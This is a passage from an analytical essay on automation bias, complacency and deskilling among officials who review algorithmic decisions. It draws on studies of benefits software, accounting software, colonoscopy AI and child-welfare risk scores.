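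Uneven scrutiny matters more. If quality-assurance staff review only the cases where a caseworker overrode the software, they will find cases where she was wrong to disagree but none where she was wrong to agree. If the official in the numerical example from *When Thinking Pays Off* still loses four points for her own mistake but only one for accepting the software's, the accuracy at which she defers to the software falls from 80 to about 71 percent. An official who is right nine times in ten then accepts advice that is wrong more than a quarter of the time.

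The municipality's rule has a purpose, since caseworkers can also depart from the law out of prejudice or carelessness, and a written reason helps a claimant challenge their decisions. Requiring reasons for some agreements as well would keep that protection and bring the effort of agreeing closer to that of disagreeing.

The municipality also has no figures to give its caseworkers on how often Avola is wrong. It did not track error metrics in its assessment of the tool's effect on fundamental rights, explaining that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached". De Troya and colleagues warn that because complaints go to the caseworker responsible for the case, the municipality may never add them up and see a pattern. Their study analysed possible hazards with eight participants from the municipality, ombudsman offices and civil society organisations. They did not observe caseworkers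 at work, so they could not measure how many give in to the pressure the study describes.

### Lapses people chose and lapses they did not notice

If people skip checks because checking isn't worth the effort, they should be able to say so. Some of the 12 regular users of generative AI interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* did; they had considered checking and decided against it. One had examined a system's work at first and then decided it was good enough to leave alone. Another accepted low-priority work without evaluating it, knew this wasn't good practice, and called it a matter of discipline rather than awareness.

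Others had not noticed that they had stopped checking. One said she might not realise it when she was very busy. Another noticed only when an AI system cited a nonexistent article, which they said "snapped me out of it". The interviewees could also stay active without evaluating anything. They approved commands, told the system to fix whatever had not worked, and looked only at whether the final result ran.

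The same researchers then tested 36 people on six programming tasks each, with an AI agent writing the code. In two of the tasks, the code had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch, and participants knew that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

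This doesn't fit well with the idea that people weigh up whether each check is worthwhile, because someone who knowingly saves time by not checking should be less sure of the result. Participants rated their own checking as less thorough on the tasks where they missed the defect, so they had some idea of how hard they had looked, but they were not much less confident.

A visible failure made little lasting difference. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after one in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it may be partly due to chance. But one correct result is very little evidence about how often an agent makes mistakes, and someone weighing the evidence carefully would hardly have changed their behaviour because of it.

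However, after participants saw how their solutions had done on the first three tasks, they fixed 51 percent of the hidden defects, up from 28 percent. They may have learned that errors were common and decided that checking was more worthwhile than they had thought. The improvement is some evidence for this but not proof, because they had also had more practice by then.

### Where the rational account falls short

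The calculation depends on the reviewer's estimate of the error rate, which her own experience will tend to make too low. With a true rate of 2 percent and a catch rate of 60 percent, she finds errors in only 1.2 percent of the files she checks. If she takes 1.2 percent as the true rate, she values a check at 4.3 minutes instead of its true value of 7.2 and skips it, even if she cares about the claimant's loss as much as her own. Once she stops checking, she finds no more errors that could correct her estimate.

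People can also be too suspicious. *Type of automation failure* (2004), a thesis on automated decision aids, found that people often think a system is less reliable than it is, and that false alarms damage trust more than misses do. An official who has dealt with a run of false fraud flags might check too much for a while. For a tool like Avola, the risk is probably too much trust. Caseworkers may think that software that "implements the law" cannot be wrong, although it can apply a correct rule to an outdated address or income.

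Not all inattention is a choice to save effort. Participants in Duley and colleagues' experiment missed failures on gauges that were in plain view. Taking in a reading may require mental effort even when looking at it requires none, but this reply makes the theory that people stop checking to save effort very hard to refute, because any lapse can be explained by assuming enough hidden effort. A better test is whether people check more when the stakes or the error rate rise. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that instructions do not prevent automation bias, which suggests that at least part of it is not a decision.

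Neither the checking model nor the formula accounts for duties. A claimant may be entitled to have someone consider her particular circumstances even if checking the average file isn't worth six minutes. The harm of 600 minutes is also an average, which could combine many people who lose a trivial sum with a few who lose their homes. An official who signs a statement that she has examined a file she never opened has lied, even if the decision is correct. An agency that finds these checks wasteful can stop requiring them and tell claimants that it has.

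### Is complacency a folk model?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, make the more basic objection that complacency explains nothing. By "folk model" they mean an everyday idea that researchers treat as scientific. They argue that such a model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a problem into measurable parts, that it is hard to refute, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant for. They recommend studying what people do and giving less weight to states of mind that researchers can only infer.

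Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, illustrates the circularity with an example from the psychologist John Flach. An investigator says that an operator lost situation awareness, her grasp of what was going on around her, because she was complacent. Asked how he knows she was complacent, he answers that she lost situation awareness. Dekker warns that such terms are used in court. In one criminal case, the prosecution argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore negligent in causing an accident that killed two people, although with hindsight anyone can find something the operator did not know.

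British railway investigations show how little the label "complacency" can add to an explanation. According to Aerossurance, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor in accidents and near misses involving track workers since 2005, and was present in 75 percent of them. After one near miss in 2015, the whole team agreed that complacency had played a part. They had walked back from the site earlier while trains were running and nothing had happened, so they expected the same after lunch, and that expectation explains the near miss without calling it complacency.

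Defenders of related ideas, such as situation awareness and trust in automation, reply that researchers have measured each of them in many experiments. A similar reply works for complacency when researchers define it as monitoring less than a stated standard requires. An eye tracker records how often someone looks, whether or not she misses anything, so the explanation need not be circular. It can also be refuted, since Bagheri and Jamieson compared people's monitoring with such a standard and found a pattern that did not fit complacency. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection still holds when an investigator has only a bad outcome and no standard, as is usual after a wrong benefit decision.

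*Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to Dekker's 2015 article, argues instead that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. In a benefits office, the employer may know the current salary and the claimant may know that she has changed jobs, while the caseworker sees only last year's figure. No one has lost any information, but it has not reached the person making the decision. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, object more broadly to treating people as parts of a work system. Their objection also applies to the checking model, which reduces the reviewer to little more than a catch rate and a cost.

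### When "negligence" is the right word

Negligence ordinarily means taking less care than a person in that position reasonably should. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test that closely resembles the checking model. Under his test, someone is negligent if the burden of a precaution would have been less than the harm multiplied by its probability. The test counts the harm to everyone, so a reviewer with enough time who skips a six-minute check worth 7.2 minutes cannot defend herself by saying that only 1.8 of those minutes were hers. She may have been negligent even though her choice was rational in the economist's sense.

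The answer depends on how much time an official has for each file. An official who works 480 minutes a day and receives 160 files has three minutes for each. If each file takes six minutes to check, she can check only half of them. She isn't negligent merely for leaving the rest unchecked, but she could be if she ignored an obvious warning on a file or checked only the shortest ones.

An official can be called complacent if she knew that the check was her job, had the time, information and authority to make it, and skipped it anyway. She can also be called complacent if she took so little care that she never found out what her job was. The word does not fit someone who looked properly and missed a difficult error, or who followed an agency policy of checking only risky files. Someone who sincerely thought she had checked is a harder case. If most of her colleagues would have missed the same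 error on the same screen, the fault is probably in the screen or the procedure. Whoever judges her has to use what the file showed that day and disregard evidence that emerged later, such as a payslip produced during an appeal.

Agencies can be negligent too, and they usually know more than the official about workloads and have more power to change them. A manager who allows three minutes for a six-minute check and records every file as reviewed is making a decision that affects other people's money. So is a manager who never measures the error rate because errors seem too rare to be worth counting.

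## How does disuse erode the ability to do the work by hand?

The calculation of when a check is worthwhile assumed that a reviewer catches 60 percent of the errors in the files she opens, no matter how rarely she opens one. Suppose that after a year of skipping checks she has lost touch with the rules and catches only 40 percent. If the error rate and the harm from each error are unchanged, a check now saves 0.02 × 0.4 × 600 = 4.8 minutes instead of 7.2, but still takes six. Each check used to save the agency a net 1.2 minutes and now loses it 1.2, so skipping checks looks correct, but only because skipping them earlier made her worse at finding errors.

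The check would stop being worthwhile even after a smaller decline, once she caught fewer than half of the errors, or sooner if she had also become slower. Her decline also makes the software appear to improve. She used to find an error in 1.2 percent of the files she checked and now finds one in 0.8 percent, so a manager who counts corrections per file checked sees a third fewer, even though the software makes as many mistakes as before.

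At this point, checking takes the present staff more time than it saves, but retraining could change that. If retraining brought the catch rate back to 60 percent, checking 10,000 files would save the agency 12,000 minutes, or 200 hours, compared with leaving them unchecked. The retraining would be worthwhile if it took less time than that. Judging one file at a time also ignores the practice each check gives staff for later ones.

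The fall from 60 to 40 percent is only an illustration. To test whether disuse has this effect, researchers need people who stopped doing a task and later had to do it again. Such people are hard to find because organisations seldom give up automation that works.

### An accounting firm that gave up its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm that gave up doing some of its work by hand. The firm, given the name AccComp in the paper, has almost 1,000 employees in northern Europe and keeps the books for other businesses. Some of its accountants handled clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars, which lose value over time. In AccComp's country, the loss of value that a company reports for tax can differ from the one in its accounts, and an accountant has to track the difference from year to year. Otherwise,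 a mismatch builds up that is hard to trace later. There is little official guidance, so accountants learn the work mainly by doing it.

Accountants at AccComp did much of their depreciation work by hand until 2008, when the firm bought specialised software. The software calculated the depreciation, kept up with changes in the law and produced reports that looked like the tax office's own form. The errors that used to bring queries from the tax office largely disappeared. As a precaution, the firm appointed one accountant as "key user", who went to outside courses and taught the others. The software could also display the reasoning behind its figures, but the accountants rarely looked at it.

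In 2015 managers at AccComp replaced the software to get a single accounting system for the whole company. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets. The key user disliked the decision and soon left. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began to ask why balance sheets did not match. The old software had automatically recorded the differences between the two kinds of depreciation, and nobody had recorded them since the switch. One accountant said they hadn't known they had to. AccComp called in consultants from the old software's vendor, who traced the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports.

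The accountants no longer knew that the step existed, so they couldn't look it up or ask a colleague about it, and outsiders noticed the error first.

The accountants asked for the automatic functions back, but managers thought the accountants should have the knowledge themselves. So the accountants studied old client records in an offline version of the software, worked backwards from its spreadsheets to its method, and read the manual and the tax rules. The firm held workshops on example cases, sent them on Chamber of Commerce courses, which were now compulsory, and had them write manuals. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the switch. AccComp recovered with help from a vendor that still knew the method and a highly proficient head of unit, but a public agency whose own software has failed might have neither.

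### How good is the evidence from one firm?

The researchers found the case by accident in November 2016, when they interviewed 13 AccComp employees about automation in general and three experienced accountants said they were struggling to do this work without the software. They returned several times until 2020, and in total held 25 interviews with 16 people, including two at the software vendor and one at the national association of accounting firms. They coded the transcripts, built a model of causes and effects from them, and asked professional accountants whether the model made sense.

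The study did not test anyone's skills. Only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss first-hand, and they were describing past years from memory. Two of the four had joined the department around the time the software arrived and had never learned the finer points of the task, so they had less to forget. The change of system and the departure of the key user would probably have caused some mistakes even in a well-practised team. But a difficult changeover alone doesn't easily explain why these accountants, who were legally responsible for the reports, left out a basic step for months without noticing.

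### The loops behind the loss

In the model, people can make a burdensome task easier in two ways. They can do it attentively and slowly get better at it, or they can hand it to software and get relief at once. The management writer Peter Senge calls the general pattern "shifting the burden", in which a quick remedy relieves the symptom but weakens the lasting remedy, as when someone drinks coffee instead of getting enough sleep.

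Relying on the software led AccComp's accountants to assume all was well, which Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call complacency. The accountants then did less of three things that had kept them skilled. The table's last column gives likely equivalents in a benefits office.

| Part of the work | What happened at AccComp | Equivalent in a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Activity awareness: following the steps of the task | Accountants stopped thinking about what the software did behind the screen | An official does not know which register the income figure comes from |
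| Competence maintenance: keeping up with the rules | One accountant often tuned out during internal training | An official skips the briefing on a new rule because the software already applies it |
| Output assessment: checking the result | Accountants sent reports to the tax agency unexamined, and one pasted the software's suggested answers into replies to the agency | An official signs a notice without comparing it with the file |

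People lose skill as they pay less attention. Doing the task by hand would then be harder, which gives them another reason to rely on the software, and the cycle repeats.

A second loop involved managers. Because the software saved time and caused no visible trouble, they saw no need to enforce their own training rules. They encouraged accountants other than the key user to attend courses but did not require it, and nobody assessed what the accountants knew. This weaker enforcement reduced attention and, as a result, skill.

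Neither loop stops on its own while the software works, because the software does whatever people have forgotten how to do. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues call this deskilling "latent" in an earlier paper on the same firm, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018). The checking example has the same structure, except that the reviewer skips checks because they aren't worth her time, whereas the accountants say they saw no danger. An agency would find it hard to tell from the outside which reason applied, and the effect on skill would be the same.

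The researchers think the software's explanations made the accountants more willing to rely on it, since they could look up the reasoning whenever they needed to. They hardly ever did, so they felt reassured but learned little from the explanations. This is a concern for anyone who buys a system for its explanations.

The researchers fitted the model to a single firm, so it can't be used to estimate how fast skill would decline at an agency or how many people would be affected. They also expect that strict professional standards, like those in hospitals, could counteract the managers' loop. Automation does not always erode skill. The 2018 paper cites a study of business software that found no deskilling, and another in which workers knew less about the task but more about the system, and performed well as a result.

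### Doctors without their AI

The accounting case lacks a measure of how well people did the task before and after automation, but a medical study provides one. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres used the tool on some days and not on others. The researchers compared the adenoma detection rate in examinations done without AI during the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after.

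The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. Their unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 examinations) before they had AI to 22.4 percent (145 of 648) afterward, a drop of six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower than before. In the later period, doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, which was higher than the unaided rate in the same months but no better than the same doctors' rate before they had any AI.

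If a reviewer's catch rate fell in the same proportion, it would go from 60 to about 47 percent. In the example, a check would then be worth 5.7 minutes, just under the time it takes, so checking would no longer be worthwhile. Caseworkers might lose less skill than these doctors did, or none at all.

The study has no comparison group of doctors who never had AI, so another change at the same time could explain the result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 over a similar length of time. The later patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. Busier doctors may also have spent less time on each inspection, but the researchers had no data on this. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as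 often as before.

Even if AI caused the decline, it may not have done so by eroding doctors' skill. Three months is a short time to lose a skill that took 28 years to learn. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who had grown used to the tool became less motivated and less focused when it was off. A lapse in effort is bad for patients, but doctors could recover from it much faster than from a loss of skill.

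### A trial that found no deskilling

A Norwegian trial supports this doubt. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI and 27.2 percent after its removal, a difference that chance could easily explain. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 percent before AI to 39.5 percent with it, then fell to 36.3 percent after its removal. Their rates before and after AI were not significantly different once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors.

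The trial doesn't directly contradict the Polish study. When the Polish doctors worked without AI, they were still using it on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once people stop using the tool. The Norwegian measure also left out the smallest polyps. The Polish doctors may have missed more of those, since they found as many advanced adenomas as before. The experienced Norwegian doctors also did no better with AI than without it. If they largely ignored the tool, they had little reason to get worse once it was gone.

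The trial could also have missed a modest loss. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. The less experienced group's last-phase examinations also took place an average of about 17 months after their first-phase ones, so growing experience could have hidden a decline. Pedersen and colleagues report that a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues (2026) found no decline in detection without AI after the tool was introduced, but that study has the same problem.

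*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill and found only the Polish study. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American in 2026 that more studies were needed to confirm the effect. On present evidence, a few months with an AI assistant probably do little lasting damage to an experienced doctor's skill. That is some comfort for agencies whose software only advises, but it applies much less to software that decides alone, because every doctor in these studies still held the camera and examined the whole bowel, with or without AI. AccComp's accountants had not done the core of their task for seven years, and officials whose agency fully automates a benefit are in much the same position.

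### Casework in Swedish municipalities

Researchers have studied how automation changes jobs in public casework, but have hardly studied whether it makes people worse at them. Much of this research comes from Sweden. Toll, Lindgren and Melin (2022) cite a survey of 127 municipalities there, in which 31 percent were using robotic process automation, software that imitates a person's clicks and keystrokes to move information between programs. Several municipalities use it for part of the work on applications for social assistance.

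*Från blankett till robot* ("From form to robot"), by Lindgren, Toll and colleagues, reports on a project that ran from 2020 to 2023 and included 74 interviews in four municipalities, at three companies that sell automation and at the national association of local authorities. The robots were fragile, and renaming a single field in a program that a robot uses can stop it working. Staff then have to take over the robot's steps as well as find and repair the fault. The robot works too fast for them to follow, so they usually depend on an email alert.

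This means staff need both the old skill of handling the case and a new one of repairing the robot. Some people who had helped to introduce a robot ended up looking after it against their wishes. The researchers also warn that careless automation leaves staff with an arbitrary set of leftover tasks, as Bainbridge had predicted for plant operators.

Some features of this work may protect skill. Before a municipality can automate a process, experienced staff have to describe each step, including its rules and sources of information. AccComp's accountants wrote their manuals only after the trouble had started, and they might have learned about the missing entries from such a description. But someone who has only read a description may still be slow and unsure with a real application. Frequent robot breakdowns also give staff regular practice, which AccComp's accountants did not get because their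 software was reliable.

Lindgren and colleagues did not measure whether caseworkers had become worse at deciding cases by hand. It was too early to expect much decline anyway, since one of the four municipalities had no robots in use and two had only a few. No published study seems to have tested the same caseworkers before and after automation. The claim that public officials lose their skills therefore depends largely on how similar they are to other workers. The accountants are the closest match, since they too applied detailed rules to other people's affairs and heard about their mistakes months later, but there were only four of them, all in one company.

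### Staff who never learn

Two of AccComp's four accountants had little chance to learn the difficult parts of the task, because the software was already doing them. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* (2026) calls this "never-skilling" and distinguishes it from the loss of a skill already learned. *Ontological deskilling* (2026), another article on medicine, argues that when a system takes over a task, trainees get fewer chances to repeat it, be corrected, and consolidate what they have learned.

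New caseworkers in a benefits office traditionally began with simple claims, such as one from a parent with one employer and a steady salary. After a few dozen of these, with corrections from a senior colleague, they knew where each figure came from and what an ordinary file looked like. Simple claims are also the easiest to automate. Once software settles them, a new caseworker's first file may come from a self-employed parent with a second job abroad. She has to learn the basic rule and its exceptions at the same time, and her senior colleague may find it quicker to do the case himself. She has also seen few ordinary files, so an odd figure is harder for her to recognise.

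The office may not notice the loss for years, because longer-serving staff can still do the work. But if a tenth of the staff leave every year and their replacements have only worked alongside the software, then after seven years, the length of time AccComp used its system, fewer than half of the staff will ever have decided an ordinary claim by hand. This can happen without anyone forgetting anything. It is also harder to fix than forgetting, because a refresher course assumes that people once knew the material.

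The less experienced Norwegian doctors are a partial counterexample. They used AI while they were still learning and performed no worse without it afterwards. However, they had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, and they still did the entire examination themselves during it. This suggests that newcomers can learn while using AI as long as they still handle ordinary cases from beginning to end. The medical articles on trainees offer concepts and arguments rather than measurements, and there is no comparable trial with new caseworkers.

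### Losses that do no harm

People have always given up skills when a tool made them unnecessary, and keeping them all would waste time that staff could spend learning something useful. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the examples of handwriting after keyboards arrived and changing gears by hand in a car. In a benefits office, staff can safely forget how to copy an address from one register to another, or how to do long division, which a spreadsheet can do if the software fails.

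Officials can't safely forget which income the law counts, because a spreadsheet will multiply whatever salary they enter, right or wrong. A skill is worth keeping if an official would need it to notice a wrong decision, to decide a case properly without the software, or to explain a decision she is responsible for. By this test, AccComp's loss of skill did harm even before 2015. The software's reports were correct, but accountants were vouching for figures they could not have defended if the tax office had asked. The firm had also made itself dependent on the vendor, which put the vendor in a strong position to raise its prices.

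AccComp's managers were reasonable to think that a few experts could keep up with the details of tax law while the others did different work, since not everyone in an office needs every skill. But they relied on a single key user, and when that person left, the firm lost most of its knowledge of the task.

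## How often do public officials follow or correct algorithmic advice?

AccComp's accountants sent out their software's figures without checking them. Workers at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, treated their software differently, and researchers could see how because of a fault in it. When someone reports that a child may be neglected or in danger, a call worker recommends whether the county should investigate the family. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each reported case, or referral, a score from 1 to 20. The tool uses county records to predict whether someone will report the child again within two years and whether the county will place the child in foster care. The worker sees the highest score for any child in the family. During the study period, if a child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the software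 marked the referral for investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

### A hotline with the wrong scores

The queries that fetched a family's records sometimes returned zeros, so the software could treat a family with a long history as if it had none. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the workers did not know about this fault and that the county did not fix it until February 2019. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores from the correct records and compared both sets of scores with the workers' decisions.

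Errors were common, though most were small. The same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, later published a longer analysis with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which examined 10,946 referrals from the months after the tool arrived. About 22 percent displayed the correct score, 53 percent a score that was too low and 24 percent one that was too high. The software should have marked 2,849 of these referrals for investigation but failed to mark 1,958 of them.

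Among referrals displaying scores of 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60 percent for investigation when the displayed score was too low, and about 30 percent otherwise. If they had only followed the software, they would have recommended investigation equally often for all referrals displaying the same score. The county then offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, and to 15 percent of the other investigated families. Workers seem to have noticed something about the families whose scores were too low that the displayed score did not reflect.

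Workers who ignored the tool would have produced the same pattern, so De-Arteaga and colleagues checked whether decisions changed when the tool arrived. Workers sent about 45 percent of referrals for investigation both before and after, but they chose different ones. They sent 71 percent of the referrals that a correct score would have marked, up from 58 percent. The increase is a little puzzling because most of those marks never appeared on the screen. Fogliato and colleagues point out that the displayed scores were usually still fairly high, and suggest that the tool may have led workers to pay more attention to a family's history.

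The workers' decisions also differed a good deal from what the software alone would have decided. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated that if the county had followed the scores, its investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With workers deciding, the gap was nine points.

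### How much the glitch can tell us

The glitch did not affect families at random, which limits what anyone can learn from it. Fogliato and colleagues compared referrals that had the same correct score, adjusting for the type of allegation, the time of year and the worker. The odds of investigation were about 70 percent higher for families whose displayed score was too low than for families whose displayed score was correct. If low scores had reassured workers, the odds would have been lower. A score that is too low is very unlikely to make a worker more worried, so these families probably differed in ways that even the correct score did not capture.

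The data therefore show that workers did not follow the score blindly, but they don't show how often workers caught its errors. Some workers may have dropped a dangerous case because of a reassuring score, and the analysis could not distinguish those cases from the rest.

The recalculated scores may also contain information that nobody had at the time of the call. The county updates its records as a case develops, such as when it identifies a different adult as the suspected abuser. If investigations led to such updates, investigated families would be more likely to have two scores that differ, and workers would look more perceptive than they were. The researchers think these updates changed the scores much less than the faulty queries did.

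Workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. The software mistakenly marked 41 referrals for investigation. The odds that workers investigated these families were about 2.4 times as high as for comparable families without the mark, and the county was less likely to find later that they needed help. With so few cases, the difference was not statistically significant by the researchers' standard, but it may reflect automation bias. The county's procedure may have contributed, since a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop a marked referral but not to investigate an unmarked one. Workers probably also feared missing a child in danger more than visiting a family unnecessarily.

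The hotline is also a poor comparison for systems that are nearly always right, because its workers often saw scores that seemed inconsistent with the file, which reminded them not to rely on the scores. An official checking Swedish income decisions gets hardly any such reminders. The researchers also counted a score as wrong if the software had calculated it from the wrong records. They did not test whether workers noticed when a correctly calculated score was a bad prediction about a family, which is much harder to notice.

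Workers departed from misleading scores in individual cases for up to two and a half years without discovering that the software was misreading the records. Each worker could attribute a strange score to something unusual about one family. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers might have spotted the problem if the tool had displayed the information behind each score, but that they might equally have trusted the display and stopped looking at the original records.

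### Did it matter who was answering the phone?

De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that the workers did well because they had learned the job before the tool existed. If so, workers who started later would do worse, as the worry about never-skilling implies. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this on 76 call workers. Eleven had long experience from before the tool was introduced, and 16 were regular staff who had started afterward. The other 49, mostly temporary workers, handled about a quarter of the referrals.

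The newer regular staff followed the score slightly more closely than experienced workers. For otherwise similar referrals, each extra point on the score raised the chance of investigation by about 1.1 percentage points when a newer worker took the call and by about 0.8 when an experienced one did. Experienced workers were also more likely to investigate in general, by roughly six percentage points at a score of 13, which is about average.

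But all three groups responded about equally to scores that were too low. Among referrals without a mark, the chance of investigation was higher when the score was too low than when a score at the same displayed level was correct, by 13.8 percentage points for experienced workers, 14.8 for newer ones and 14.0 for temporary ones. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

This is mildly reassuring about staff who have only ever worked with software. However, the newer workers still handled each call from beginning to end, much as the less experienced Norwegian doctors still did the whole colonoscopy. The newer workers could also open the same records and had experienced colleagues nearby. The comparison covers December 2016 to July 2018, so none of them had used the tool for more than two years. It is not evidence of how an office would perform after everyone who had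 worked without the tool had left.

### Caseworkers who hardly changed their minds

Transcripts of officials' meetings can give some indication of what they thought when they saw a score, which decision records do not show. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided which of 207 child welfare reports to investigate. The county randomly chose which teams could see a risk score. The score ran from 1 to 20 and was based on 460 pieces of information about a child's past contact with public services, but not on the new report.

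The teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each case. They read the family's history and the new report, discussed them, and looked at the score only after reaching a view. If the score supported their view, they moved on, and the researchers never saw a team question such a score. The teams found scores in the middle of the range useless. When a score differed from their view, they usually explained why they thought the tool was wrong. One team decided against an investigation despite a score of 19, because the concerns about the family were old and the county had already looked into them.

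Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. One caseworker said of the score, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think." In one of the two cases, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse but reconsidered some unexplained cuts after seeing a score of 16. In the other, which involved alleged sexual abuse, a score of 20 led caseworkers to alert colleagues already handling an earlier report about the child.

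A regression showed no association between score and decision (a coefficient of −0.02 per point, p = 0.72), but the sample is small. Given the standard error of 0.04, a score ten points higher could correspond to odds of investigation anywhere from about 60 percent lower to about 80 percent higher. The transcripts are better evidence that scores seldom changed caseworkers' minds, although the tool was new and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

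Officials can act independently of the software and still judge badly. Some caseworkers admitted that they had not read the training material or did not know what the scores meant. They often attributed high scores to a parent's criminal record, which the tool did not use. An official who accepts every score that matches her own view and finds a reason to dismiss the rest learns little from the tool, and she would dismiss a correct score as readily as a wrong one.

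### A county where the tool worked only in the morning

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, conducted a larger study of screening teams in one county in the western United States. From December 2021, because of an accident of office technology, the teams could see a risk score in their morning meetings but not in their afternoon ones. The data cover about 130,000 instances of a child named in a referral, though the main regressions use between 6,845 and 22,804 of them. The researchers conclude that access to the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk children and shifted some of the remaining cases to a less intrusive procedure, and that these effects faded.

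The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. After the tool arrived, teams investigated 48 percent of cases in the morning and 37 percent in the afternoon, although the average risk score was the same. In a regression that also includes earlier cases, the direction reverses, and the investigation rate was 3.6 percentage points lower when the tool was available. In the version with the most adjustments, the rate was 3.7 points lower for children at very low risk, which could easily be chance, and nearly five points higher for those at high risk.

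The study's design also has problems. Haim and Vaithianathan describe comparing how morning and afternoon decisions changed when the tool arrived, but they also report that unreliable time records meant they could not separate morning from afternoon meetings throughout the earlier period. The two sessions also received somewhat different cases. Vaithianathan works at the university centre that helped to develop the Douglas County tool, so the study is not a fully independent test of such tools. It supports the view that the score did not transform decisions, but it is weak evidence about the direction of the score's effect.

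Teams consulted the score more often as the months passed, but its effect on their decisions shrank. This is roughly the opposite of what one would expect if officials were becoming complacent. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that screeners may have learned to disregard the score, or may have come to judge risk so much as the tool does that seeing the score made no difference. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, which have very different implications for readiness. An official who has adopted the tool's way of judging risk may no longer provide much of an independent check on it, even if she never looks at the score.

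### Do people trust an algorithm more than an expert?

Experiments can control factors that the field studies could not. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction that conflicted with warning signs from other sources, and the researchers varied whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. Following the algorithm more than the expert would count as automation bias.

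| Participants | Did they follow the algorithm more than the expert? | Did they follow advice more when it fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | No evidence of it | Not tested |
| 904 citizens | No evidence of it | Yes, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert |
| 1,345 civil servants | No evidence of it | No evidence of it |

The researchers call the tendency in the last column "selective adherence". For example, an official might accept a warning about a claimant from a minority group but doubt the same warning about someone else. Human review would then correct the software's errors for some people but not for others.

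The researchers suggest that civil servants did not show this tendency because they took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. That is plausible, but the civil servants also differed from the citizens in their jobs and training, so the scandal may have had little effect. If it did make them more careful, they could become less so as their memory of it fades.

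Alon-Barkat and Busuioc give good reason to doubt that civil servants defer to algorithms more than to human experts. However, their test looks for a difference between the two, so a civil servant who accepted any official-looking recommendation without checking would show no automation bias. She would show plenty under the definition used for benefits officials, because she relied on the recommendation instead of the evidence. The study was also not designed to measure how well someone checks a case after hundreds of correct recommendations.

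Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed frontline officials about how they used algorithmic tools. Most said they combined the tool with their own judgement. Ignoring it was the next most common response, and deferring to it was rare. Their use seemed to depend on whether they understood the tool and saw value in it, how they regarded human judgement, whether they could modify the tool, and whether it matched their expectations.

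Interviews probably understate how much officials defer to software, because few professionals like to say that they do what the computer tells them. People may also be unaware of it, as were some of the AI users in *Looks Fine to Me*, who had not noticed when they stopped checking. Still, Snow's account fits the child-welfare studies, in which researchers examined actual decisions and also found officials who neither obeyed the software nor rejected it on principle.

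### Systems that officials seldom overrode

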